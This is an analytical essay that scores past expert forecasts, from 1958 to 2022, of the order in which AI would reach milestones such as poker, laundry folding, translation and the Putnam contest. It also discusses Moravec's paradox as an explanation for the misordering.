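Much of a salesperson's job is conversation, and language models can now answer most questions about a product and recommend another. The rest is manual work. In a clothing shop, an employee finds the right size, brings it to the fitting room and refolds what customers leave behind, so the laundry milestone is part of this job. The researchers' forecasts in 2016 were consistent with this, since they expected AI to manage the folding nine years before the whole job.

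The survey told respondents to ignore any advantage a worker has simply from being human, so customers' preference for human salespeople does not count against the machine. Online shops have already replaced many salespeople by removing the need for a shop floor. It is unclear whether that counts as doing the same job better and more cheaply, though on a generous reading retail sales is arguably further along than truck driving. On the ordinary reading, a robot would have to work in the shop, and no robot yet does the whole job.

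Surgical robots are common in hospitals, but a surgeon controls nearly all of them by hand. Experiments with robots that operate on their own have so far used animals. In 2022 a team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers reported that its robot had sewn together the cut ends of intestines in four live pigs. The robot's stitches were more even than surgeons' stitches, although people sometimes had to correct its aim.

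In 2025 another Johns Hopkins group went further, using the same kind of training as the folding robots. Its model learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders. The 17-step procedure was to place clips on a duct and an artery and cut between the clips. The model completed every step on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, without a person taking over. It often missed a grip at first and corrected itself, and it worked more slowly than a skilled surgeon.

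The organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. A surgeon also decides whether to operate and handles complications that may arise once in a thousand operations. Few recordings of such complications exist, and a robot cannot safely learn about them by trial and error on patients. Regulators will also want long trials, although the survey's question is about feasibility, not approval. The forecast of 2053 may prove much too late, but nothing in these experiments suggests that surgeons will be fully automatable before truck drivers.

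## How closely the whole predicted order matched the actual one

The experts correctly expected AI to reach the poker milestone early, but wrongly expected it to fold laundry long before it reached the Putnam contest milestone. Individual hits and misses like these don't show how accurate the predicted order was as a whole. Levermore and Alexander each tried to measure that in 2023, and both found that the experts knew a little about which tasks would come first. They used different methods, and both results are weaker than they look.

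### Shuffling the dates

In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the 2016 respondents had expected about nine by then. The totals are close, but they don't show whether the respondents correctly predicted which milestones would be met.

He scored them with the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

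Levermore used the median answers of respondents who had named a year to find the chance they gave each milestone within 5.5 years. He allowed labs one more year to carry out a task that had become feasible. Where 5.5 years fell between two answers, he rounded down. Respondents had given poker a 90% chance by then, so its squared error was 0.01. Angry Birds had a 50% chance after four years and 90% after six, so it counted as 50% and its error was 0.25. Transcription counted as 10%, and its error was 0.81 because Levermore judged that machines could already do it. The average error was 0.21.

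*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), a nearly identical version on AI Impacts' blog, gives 0.19. Neither version explains the difference, but it could come from how one achievement was judged. Levermore's table yields 0.21 as it stands, and 0.19 if one of the six achievements counted as 10% forecasts is marked as not having happened.

To test the predicted order, Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones. This changed only which milestone got which forecast, so any loss of accuracy came from losing the order. The score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest.

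But he shuffled only once, and that shuffle was unlucky. The average score over all possible shuffles of the same table is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, equivalent to expecting nine of the 32, would have scored 0.22. By this measure, the experts gained almost nothing by giving different milestones different chances.

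The poor match is partly due to the measure. After the rounding, 24 of the 32 milestones had the same 10% chance, including telephone banking and publishable theorems. The experts had put those two 44 years apart, but that gap doesn't count toward the score.

### The 2022 respondents

For the second survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to do the tasks and the actual order. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship.

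The respondents also put future dates on tasks that AI had already done. Alexander dates writing quicksort in Python and grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects to 2021, but the 2022 respondents expected both in 2025. Perhaps they assumed that a survey would not ask about something already achieved, and so took the question to mean a harder task. Alexander checked this with the five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT, none of which had been met when the survey closed. The right answer was about three months, but the respondents' medians were between four and ten years, much the same as for the other milestones.

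His explanation is that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the year of the survey: about three for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for medium-sounding ones, and about 50 for ones that sound hard. If AI managed a medium-sounding task in 2023, respondents in 2016 would then look prescient and respondents in 2022 would look foolish, although both groups gave much the same answer.

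The predicted dates moved later by a median of three years between the two surveys. They would have moved six years if respondents had always placed milestones the same number of years away, and not at all if respondents had held to particular calendar years. Alexander reads the actual shift as halfway between the two.

His own tables fit a slightly different explanation, in which people choose from a few round numbers. Among the 2016 respondents who named a year, 15 of the 32 milestones had a median of exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 had a median of exactly five. Eight milestones went from ten to five. Forecasts for the hard-sounding tasks shortened too, from 50 years to 15 for theorems and from 35 to five for the Putnam.

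Round-number answers make it hard to read an order from the predictions. In 2022, half the tasks on the list shared the predicted date 2027, including poker, laundry, Lego, transcription and the Putnam. These tasks were effectively unranked against each other, so a low correlation was likely whatever order they were achieved in.

### The last four milestones

Four of the 32 still need a verdict before the whole order can have a score. Three of them concern vision.

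Grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects was eighth in the 2016 order, with a median of 7.4 years, and Alexander's date of 2021 is reasonable. The same year suits filming a scene from a new angle, which Levermore also counted as met, although two of Alexander's three tables leave it unmet. Today's general models can probably recognise an object after one labelled picture, but nobody seems to have compared them with people on objects that are new to the models, so this milestone stays unmet. Working out the physical laws of a virtual world also stays unmet. Programs that fit equations to recorded motion are old, but no public demonstration seems to cover an agent that plans its own experiments and then writes down the laws.

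### Ten milestones, pair by pair

Concordance is the share of milestone pairs that the experts put in the right order, among all pairs whose actual order is known. The experts expected poker before laundry, and AI has mastered poker but not laundry, so that pair is right. They also expected laundry before the school essay, but AI mastered the essay first, so that pair is wrong. Guessing would give a concordance of 50% on average.

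The table lists ten well-known milestones with the medians from Grace and colleagues and the dates on the stricter reading.

| Milestone | Median, years from 2016 | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 3 | Not yet |
| Poker | 3.6 | 2019 |
| Laundry | 5.6 | Not yet |
| StarCraft | 6 | Not yet |
| Translation | 8 | 2025 |
| Simple Python code | 8.2 | 2021 |
| Lego | 8.4 | Not yet |
| School essay | 9.6 | 2023 |
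| Putnam | 33.8 | 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 43.4 | Not yet |

The ten milestones form 45 pairs. In ten of these pairs, neither milestone has been met, and in one other, translation and the Putnam, both were met in the same year. That leaves 34 pairs whose actual order is known, and the experts predicted 17 of them (50%) correctly.

Five of the 17 errors come from Angry Birds, because AI did all five of the completed tasks before it. Laundry and StarCraft add four errors each. Lego adds two, because the essay and the Putnam both came before it, and the last two come from translation, which came after Python and the essay. Of the 17 correct pairs, 12 involve poker, which the experts rightly put near the start, or theorems, which they put last.

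Several of these dates are open to dispute. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Pairs in known order | Right | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| Theorems met in 2026 | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Python left out, as having no clear date | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Translation met in 2024 | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| StarCraft met in 2019 | 37 | 22 | 59% |
| Angry Birds left out, as neglected | 29 | 17 | 59% |
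| Angry Birds feasible before poker | 38 | 26 | 68% |

Dating the essay milestone to 2022 doesn't change the experts' score. The dispute over theorems matters a lot for judging how far AI has come, but it lowers their score by only five percentage points. StarCraft and Angry Birds matter more. The experts would have 31 of 40 pairs right if AlphaStar's ladder ranking is good enough and a well-funded lab could have won at Angry Birds by 2018, though both judgments are generous to them.

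With so few milestones, luck also plays a large part. About two-thirds of random orders would score between 35% and 65% on these ten.

### All 32 milestones

The ten are famous partly because the forecasts for them went wrong, so they may be an unfair sample. On the full list, 13 milestones have a date on the stricter reading and 19 remain unmet. That gives 313 pairs in a known order, after leaving out two pairs with identical medians. The experts ordered 179 of these pairs (57%) correctly.

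Under the looser readings, the experts do slightly better, with 222 of 361 pairs (61%) in the right order. In these readings, the standard Atari test set counts as all the games, single sentences count as reading aloud, and a program that sorts counts as learning to sort. Theorem proving counts as achieved in 2026, and translation, the essay and the two kinds of web question take their earlier dates.

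These figures are close to Alexander's, even though he scored a different survey. Kendall's correlation, a common type, is twice the concordance minus one when there are no ties, so a concordance of 57% corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. Alexander does not say which type of correlation he used, but 0.14 is in the middle of his range.

A random order would score at least 57% about one time in five, and at least 61% about one time in 13. The experts' order was therefore probably a little better than guessing, but the milestones alone are not enough to establish even that.

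### How much weight the figure can bear

Of the 32 medians from 2016, 24 lie between 5.6 and 12.4 years. Each median comes from only a few dozen answers, so many adjacent milestones in the predicted order could easily have swapped places. For example, the experts get credit for putting Python ahead of Lego, but those two medians are only 0.2 years apart.

The averaging method can matter even more. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, re-analysed the 2016 answers. They took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that define a curve, instead of averaging the curves, which made the result less sensitive to extreme answers. This moved the predicted date for the full set of Atari games from around the start of 2025, 8.8 years after the survey, to late 2033.

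The crowded middle of the list only partly explains the low score. Without the Putnam, theorems and the bestseller, which the experts put far behind the rest, concordance is 56%, almost the same as before. The experts did not place this late group well either, since the Putnam has been met while 18 of the tasks they expected before it are still unmet.

Nine of the 13 dated milestones also fell between 2021 and 2023, and several of those came from one system, ChatGPT. An expert who failed to foresee general-purpose language models would get many pairs wrong for that one reason. The 313 pairs therefore amount to far fewer than 313 independent tests, and the odds of one in five and one in 13 make the result look firmer than it is.

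In 171 pairs, neither milestone has been met yet. The final concordance will be 72% if AI does the remaining 19 tasks in exactly the order the experts predicted, with no two in the same year, and 37% if it does them in the reverse order. A series of new robots could raise or lower the concordance considerably.

### Every task before surgery

No outcome could fully match the predicted order, because some of the answers contradict one another. The 2023 combined forecast from Grace and colleagues had machines doing every task better than people in 2047, surgeons and AI researchers being automated later, and the last human occupation being automated in 2116. Surgery is itself a task, so its date cannot be later than the date for every task.

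Mostly different people answered the two sets of questions, so this order doesn't mean that individual respondents contradicted themselves. Respondents asked about every task were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations were not, but a gap of 69 years is too large for that difference to explain. Respondents asked about occupations also had to consider four specific jobs, and name a job likely to be among the last automated, before giving a date for all occupations. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

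Asked to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). These respondents were AI researchers, and in the same survey they expected AI to write simple Python code before it reached any other milestone. A programmer does much more than write quicksort, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how much forecasts about a job and a task in the same field can differ.

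Zhang and colleagues found a similar lack of connection within individuals' answers. In their 2019 survey, each person gave dates for a few milestones and for human-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. The dates for the milestones were not significantly correlated with the dates for human-level machine intelligence, although one would expect people who thought it was close to give early dates for the milestones too. Respondents do not seem to have based their answers on a single picture of how AI would develop.

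Tasks and occupations therefore belong in separate rankings. The 2023 forecasts can reasonably be used to compare the laundry task with the Lego task, or surgeons with truck drivers, but they are little help in judging whether surgeons' work would be automated before or after AI could prove publishable theorems.

### Did anyone else do better?

The 2019 survey provides the closest comparison, with usable forecasts from 296 researchers on 18 of the 2016 milestones. Zhang and colleagues asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", which avoids the problem of tasks that are feasible but neglected. Angry Birds was still expected first, with a median forecast of late 2022.

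Forecasts for the milestones expected last changed much more. Compared with the 2016 answers, with both sets averaged in the new way, the Putnam moved 29 years closer, the bestseller 25 years and theorems 12 years. Respondents gave the new forecasts three years before ChatGPT and several months before GPT-3. The mathematics forecasts clearly moved in the right direction, well before any AI system had won an olympiad medal.

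The 2019 respondents did no better on the other milestones. Those who named a year gave Python a median of ten years, the same as laundry, but Codex was writing such programs less than two years later. Only 11 people answered that version of the Python question. Seven of the ten milestones in the worked example appear in both surveys with much the same wording: Angry Birds, laundry, translation, Python, Lego, the Putnam and theorems. Among respondents who named a year, the predicted order was correct for 6 of 13 pairs in 2019 and 5 in 2016.

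Professional forecasters have mostly answered questions that don't show what order they expected tasks to fall in. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts were more accurate about olympiad gold than superforecasters, who expected it later, but there were only a few questions about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave 2050 as the date for AI outperforming professionals. That forecast leaves out manual work, so it doesn't show whether the panel expects robots to lag behind office software. AI researchers in 2023 expected machines to do every task, including physical ones, by 2047. The two groups answered at different times and used different definitions, but machines can't do every task before they can do the non-manual ones, so at least one group is wrong.

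In the 2025 AI Digest survey, respondents predicted benchmark scores and company revenues for the end of that year. Such forecasts can be too high or too low, but they don't show which tasks respondents expected AI to do first.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A group can get the pace right and the order wrong, as the 2016 respondents nearly did in Levermore's count. One of Todd's own misses does bear on order, because mathematics was still arriving sooner than expected ten years after the first survey, even after AI had won olympiad medals. Todd was more bullish than most, and he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath,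 a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

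## Orders predicted between 1958 and 2009

Two founders of the field predicted dates for several AI tasks in a 1958 paper, almost 60 years before the 2016 survey. A panel of experts did the same in 1964, as did participants at a small conference in 2009. Their tasks mostly differ from the survey's milestones, so only kinds of task can be compared, for example by checking whether earlier experts also expected robots to do housework too soon or machines to do research mathematics too late.

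### Four predictions for 1967

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted four developments in computing within ten years. Simon had presented the paper in November 1957 at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. The forecast was only their own opinion, though both were writing some of the first AI programs.

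| Prediction | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | By 1967 | Met in 1997 |
| Discovering and proving an important theorem | By 1967 | 2026; 1996 if settling a minor question posed by people counts |
| Music that critics value | By 1967 | Perhaps the 1990s, but no clear date |
| Most theories in psychology in the form of programs, or statements about programs | By 1967 | Not met |

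In 1967 the best chess program played like a mediocre club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 30 years later. The predicted theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States settled an algebra question from the 1930s, but people had posed it, and few mathematicians would call the answer important. In August 2026 Claude found a theorem about the zeta function while failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a better match for "discover". The prediction about psychology concerns the habits of psychologists, so it is little help in comparing the order of AI tasks.

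Simon and Newell gave all four predictions the same deadline, so they predicted no order to score. But they implied that the chess title and an important theorem were about equally far away, and on the stricter reading the two were almost 30 years apart.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had a reason to be optimistic about computers doing mathematics. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of theorems in logic, which they considered creative work. Other programs of the time played fairly good draughts and basic chess, and composed music in the style of Palestrina. However, the theorems Simon and Newell's program proved were simple and already known, and each step of a proof came from a short list of rules.

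Computers had so far dealt with problems that people could state in numbers, and Simon and Newell thought that vaguer problems would come next. One of their examples was drafting a sick-leave policy, where an executive is looking for words rather than numbers. Computers could do this well by 2022, when ChatGPT came out. That was 25 years after a computer beat the world chess champion, but before one discovered an important theorem.

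Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that the most expert and imaginative people in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate its difficulties. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two people, who may not have been typical. A review of past AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was in some of the best-known predictions from 1956 to 1973.

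### The RAND panel of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, consulted far more people for RAND, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. After each round, the organisers share the spread of answers and the reasons given for unusual ones, then ask the experts to reconsider.

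Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from space travel to the prevention of war, each went through four rounds about two months apart. The average panel returned only 14 or 15 questionnaires per round, so the forecasts on automation probably come from fewer people than any of the 2016 medians.

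The automation panel dated 25 developments. Each date is the median of the years by which respondents thought the development had an even chance of happening, which is close to the survey's median year. The table lists eight of these developments, all with fairly clear outcomes. Where Gordon and Helmer's text has no exact date for a development, the table gives the dates of the nearest developments above and below it in the list.

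| Place in 1964 | Development | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Direct links from shops to banks to check credit | 1974–1979 | Around 1980 |
| 9 | Automated search of legal information | 1974–1979 | 1973 |
| 10 | Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Around 2016 |
| 11 | Automated rapid transit | 1974–1979 | 1981, with no staff on board |
| 16 | Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | Not met |
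| 18 | Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 for the verbal part |
| 21 | Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020 for driverless taxis |
| 22 | Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | Mid-1990s, on the web |

These eight form 28 pairs, and the panel put 19 of them (68%) in the right order. That is better than the 57% the 2016 researchers achieved on their full list. But a random order of eight items would do at least as well about one time in seven, and some of the dates are debatable. For example, London had self-driving trains with an attendant in the cab in 1968, and counting them lowers the score to 61%.

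Four of the nine errors involve the home newspapers. The panel expected them after translators, household robots, high-IQ machines and self-driving cars, but they came before all four. Sending text to a home computer requires only cheap computers and a network, not machine intelligence. The panel seems to have badly underestimated how soon people would have both.

The panel made two more errors by expecting robots before the high-IQ machine and self-driving cars. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002, but they do only one easy chore. If they met the description, the panel's score would rise to 71%.

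Still, the panel expected some skilled work to be automated before menial work. It put robots 16th, after translation, legal searches and the automated interpretation of medical symptoms. It also expected managers to use automatic decision-making widely by 1979, before robots collected refuse. Gordon and Helmer seem to have been especially doubtful about housework. They included menial robot services in their sketch of the year 2000, but household robots only in their sketch of 2100.

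### Agreement without accuracy

The Delphi method is meant to bring experts' answers closer together, and it usually did. When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the range of the middle half of answers typically shrank by more than a third, partly because they improved the wording. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". When they asked the question about IQ tests instead, half of the answers fell between 1985 and 2025. That range narrowed to 1984–2000 after they explained what it meant for a machine to "comprehend" a test.

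A minority expected the machine within about 20 years because they thought pattern recognition would be solved by then. In 2023, a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard IQ test and put its score at 155. The parts with diagrams were harder for language models, so the date is later if the whole test counts. The experts agreed most closely on their final range, but it missed the actual date by more than 20 years. The wider range from the previous round included 2023.

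The panel still disagreed considerably about most distant developments. On average, the middle half of its answers spanned about as many years as the development was away. For something 15 years off, the range was about 15 years, so it means little that the panel put legal searches just ahead of translation. Small differences between the 2016 medians also mean little in the middle of the list, where many milestones are close together.

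A separate panel on scientific breakthroughs also expected translation early, so the early date is more than noise. That panel put automated translators fourth of 31 breakthroughs, just ahead of new organs through transplants or artificial replacements. Surgeons performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, whereas machine translation lost much of its funding after a committee advising the American government concluded in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

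Automated translators arrived about 40 years later than experts had predicted, and after several developments that the experts had expected to follow them. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) lists automated translators among the predictions that came true.

### Factories without workers

Engineers made a similar forecast about industrial automation in the 1970s. According to a 1975 paper quoted in Michel Baudin's blog post *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (2020), an international institution for production research ran a Delphi-type study that reached good agreement on 94 developments. More than a quarter of them pointed to fully computer-run factories well before the end of the century. The median forecast was 1980 for the wide use of software that could automate every step in making a part, and 1985 for the automation of complete plants.

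General Motors had already installed a robot arm to handle hot metal parts in 1961, three years before the RAND study. Such an arm repeats the same movements at a fixed station, and the part is always in the same place. Running a complete plant also means fitting cables, clearing jams and dealing with parts that arrive in the wrong position. A few factories now run for long periods with almost nobody inside, but most still need people for this work.

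The engineers therefore expected it to take only about five years to go from automating one job to automating the whole plant. The 2016 researchers may have made a similar mistake about Lego when they expected robots to take less than a decade to go from joining single large pieces to assembling any set.

### A 2009 conference

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's. The 21 respondents completed a paper survey that was not anonymous. They worked toward a goal that most AI researchers then avoided, so they were probably more optimistic than the rest of the field.

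The survey asked about four milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince a judge in a typed conversation that it is human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the dates by which respondents expected a 50% chance of reaching each of the three milestones below superhuman level.

| Milestone | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
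|---|---|---|
| Pass a third-grade exam, for children of about nine | 2030 | Met in about 2022 |
| Pass the Turing test | 2040 | Met in 2025, in five-minute conversations |
| Do research worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2045 | Not met; 2026 if mathematics with human guidance counts |
| Superhuman AI | Last, or tied for last | Not met |

The date for the Turing test comes from an experiment at the University of California, San Diego. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a particular character. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass.

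The median order is correct for all five pairs whose actual order is known, but most of the order was easy to predict. AI would obviously pass a child's exam before doing Nobel-level research, and it could hardly surpass people before matching them. The only difficult choice was where to put the Turing test, and the respondents disagreed about it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that they apparently agreed on little about the order except that superhuman AI would not come before the rest.

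The respondents' reasons are more informative than the medians. One respondent thought Nobel-level research would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Another thought both required the same intelligence, but that a machine would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion to pass the Turing test. A third suggested that machines might pass the school exam first, through better language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a child.

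The respondent who mentioned language processing came closest to what happened. The other two apparently expected a machine to become highly intelligent first and then learn to act human. Language models learn from human-written text, so they pick up human habits of speech from the start. Imitating a person turned out to be much easier than doing original research.

### Housework, translation and mathematics

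The clearest recurring error was expecting household robots too early relative to other milestones. The RAND panel expected them before a machine with a very high IQ, and the 2016 researchers expected laundry folding before the school essay and the Putnam contest. The RAND panel correctly expected translation before housework, but the 2016 researchers put laundry folding ahead of translation. Some of this difference comes from the questions, because the panel was dating the widespread use of robots for several jobs, which should come later than the first machine able to do a single chore. Even so, experts do not seem to have become better between 1964 and 2016 at judging how hard housework is for machines.

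Experts expected translation too early in both the 1964 and 2016 orders, but the error was much smaller in 2016. In 1964, they placed it ahead of electronic newspapers, which arrived about 20 years before it. They also expected it 11 to 16 years before the high-IQ machine, but the actual gap was about seven years. In 2016, researchers placed it only slightly ahead of Python and the school essay, both of which arrived before it.

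The RAND panel put car autopilots 21st of 25, after the high-IQ machine, but driverless taxis came before such a machine. In 2016 the researchers expected truck driving to be the first of their four occupations to be automated, which is still possible.

Experts have placed mathematics both too early and too late in the order. In 1958 Simon and Newell, two of the leading researchers, thought it would be among the first things machines did well. They expected an important theorem by the same deadline as the chess title, but it came decades later. The 2016 researchers put the Putnam contest and publishable theorems at the end of their list, but machines matched the best Putnam entrants while most of the other tasks remained undone. The RAND automation panel had no mathematical item. The 2009 respondents were right to expect top-level research after the school exam and the Turing test.

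## Explanations of the misordering

In 2016 the researchers ordered similar milestones more accurately than different ones. The 32 milestones fall into seven kinds: games, speech and translation, text and songs, programming, mathematics, physical tasks, and vision (including the laws of a virtual world). On the stricter dates, the researchers correctly ordered 33 of the 45 pairs of the same kind (73%) and 146 of the 268 mixed pairs (54%). For example, they correctly expected machines to transcribe speech before translating an unknown language, but mistakenly put folding laundry before ordinary translation.

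Luck accounts for part of the difference. The researchers got all nine speech and translation pairs right, and without those pairs the figure is 67%. Even so, a good explanation mainly has to show why comparisons between kinds went wrong. The table compares seven explanations with some of the cases, and more than one explanation can be true.

| Explanation | Fits | Does not fit | Usable in 2016? |
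|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and crowded medians | StarCraft, reading aloud, the middle of the list | The Putnam, laundry | Partly |
| Judging by human difficulty | Laundry, Lego, the Putnam | Poker, running, Angry Birds | Yes |
| Extending the research of the day | Angry Birds, StarCraft, the school essay | Laundry, Go | Only as a warning |
| Supply of data | The school essay, Python, laundry | Poker, the Putnam, running | Partly |
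| Automatic checking | Poker, the Putnam | Angry Birds, the school essay | Yes, for proofs |
| One system for many tasks | The school essay, answering questions, explaining moves | Laundry, Angry Birds | No |
| Effort and money | Angry Birds, Go, learned sorting | Laundry, telephone banking | Yes, but the survey ruled it out |

### Wording and crowded medians

Some of the apparent errors, such as the placement of StarCraft, come from the strict wording of the milestones, but looser readings raise concordance only from 57% to 61%.

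Crowding matters more, because the two median forecasts are at most five years apart in 203 of the 313 pairs with a known order. The researchers ordered 101 of these correctly, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin, and 78 of the other 110 (71%). The small gaps therefore carried no detectable information about the order, and including those pairs lowers the overall score from 71% to 57%.

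That leaves 32 errors across gaps of more than five years. In 18 of them, the Putnam came before a task that the researchers had expected at least 16 years sooner. Seven more involve Angry Birds. In the other seven, the researchers expected laundry, StarCraft, learned sorting or the 20-minute Atari task before running or before video from a new angle. Counting theorems as met in 2026 adds another 18 large errors. Crowding can't explain mistakes of this size, and changes in wording would remove only a few of them.

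### Judging by human difficulty

The researchers may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Almost anyone can fold a shirt, but few people can prove a publishable theorem, even after years of training. The order of difficulty may be reversed for computers.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This pattern became known as Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the main passages in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026).

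Moravec explained the misordering by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. They don't notice how bad they are at abstract thought, or how good they are at seeing and moving, because until recently they could compare themselves only with other people, who are the same.

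In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every 20 years. At that rate, computers would close the gap in perception and movement in 40 years, or by about 2031.

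Moravec knew about the paradox but, like the 2016 researchers, still expected household robots far too early. In the 1991 essay he predicted that robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and would reason like people only in the 2030s. He expected separate reasoning programs to keep improving in the meantime.

In 1997 Moravec came closer to stating an order, in a passage reprinted in *AI: The Great Flood*. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers gradually flood from the bottom up, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He was right to place hand-eye coordination among the last. But ChatGPT could hold a fluent conversation years before AI proved important theorems, and a robot outran the best human runners while other robots were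 still slow at folding shirts.

The 2016 order also only partly follows how hard the tasks are for people. Laundry is near the start and mathematics is at the end, which fits. But three of the first four milestones required beating the best human players, and recognising an object after seeing it once, which small children can do, came fifteenth. The researchers evidently knew that machines could be good at things people find hard, at least in games.

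Moravec's paradox does not easily explain why Angry Birds has been hard for machines. The game needs no body, its pictures are simple cartoons, and computers have calculated the paths of projectiles since the 1940s. Predicting how a tower will fall may be an ancient skill, which would fit the paradox, but hardly anyone in 2016 would have used the paradox to predict that machines would win the Putnam before they could win at Angry Birds.

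### Critics and defenders of the paradox

Five years before Moravec's book, Allen Newell, co-author of the 1958 predictions, called it a myth that recognition is the hard part of intelligence and reasoning an easy addition. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), he traced this belief to a split among researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. Those who wrote programs that manipulated symbols worked on games, puzzles and proofs, while those who built networks and similar systems worked on recognising letters, speech and images. Each group chose the tasks that suited its methods. The first group thought recognition was intellectually shallow, and the belief that it was the hard part arose in response.

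Narayanan also argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers mostly discuss the tasks that fit it. They take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out both groups makes it seem that what is hard for people is easy for machines.

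The same criticism applies to the survey, because its organisers developed the list of tasks by interviewing machine-learning researchers. If the list had included a dozen tasks like predicting share prices, difficulty for humans might have looked like a fairly good guide.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary argument, since reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill. Moravec's paradox can also go out of date quickly. Computer vision was a standard example until recognition improved dramatically in about 2012. Most of the ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

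Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, come closer to a direct test. They gave people and three AI models the same 100 puzzles, 20 of each of five types, which were easy enough for both to solve reliably. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models wrote while reasoning.

Within each type of puzzle, the ones that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

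The 2016 order has a similar pattern, with reasonable comparisons between tasks of the same kind and poor ones between tasks of different kinds. Response time and length of reasoning are different measures, and small puzzles are very unlike surgery or songwriting. But the result suggests that difficulty for humans is a useful guide when the tasks are similar.

In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, agents scored badly on 76% of the tasks that people expected to be hard for humans and 44% of those they expected to be easy. Expected human difficulty therefore helped predict how agents would do, but they still did badly on many easy tasks because they had trouble seeing the screen and interacting with it. *CogToM* (2026) tested whether models could work out what people know and think. On most types of question, models did best where human experts agreed most. The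 exception was questions about perception, where the experts always agreed but the models averaged below 30%.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) is the most detailed recent defence of the paradox. The human genome contains a few hundred megabytes of information, while a description of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. Evolution could therefore only improve the brain's general design and its methods of learning, rather than encode skills directly in the connections.

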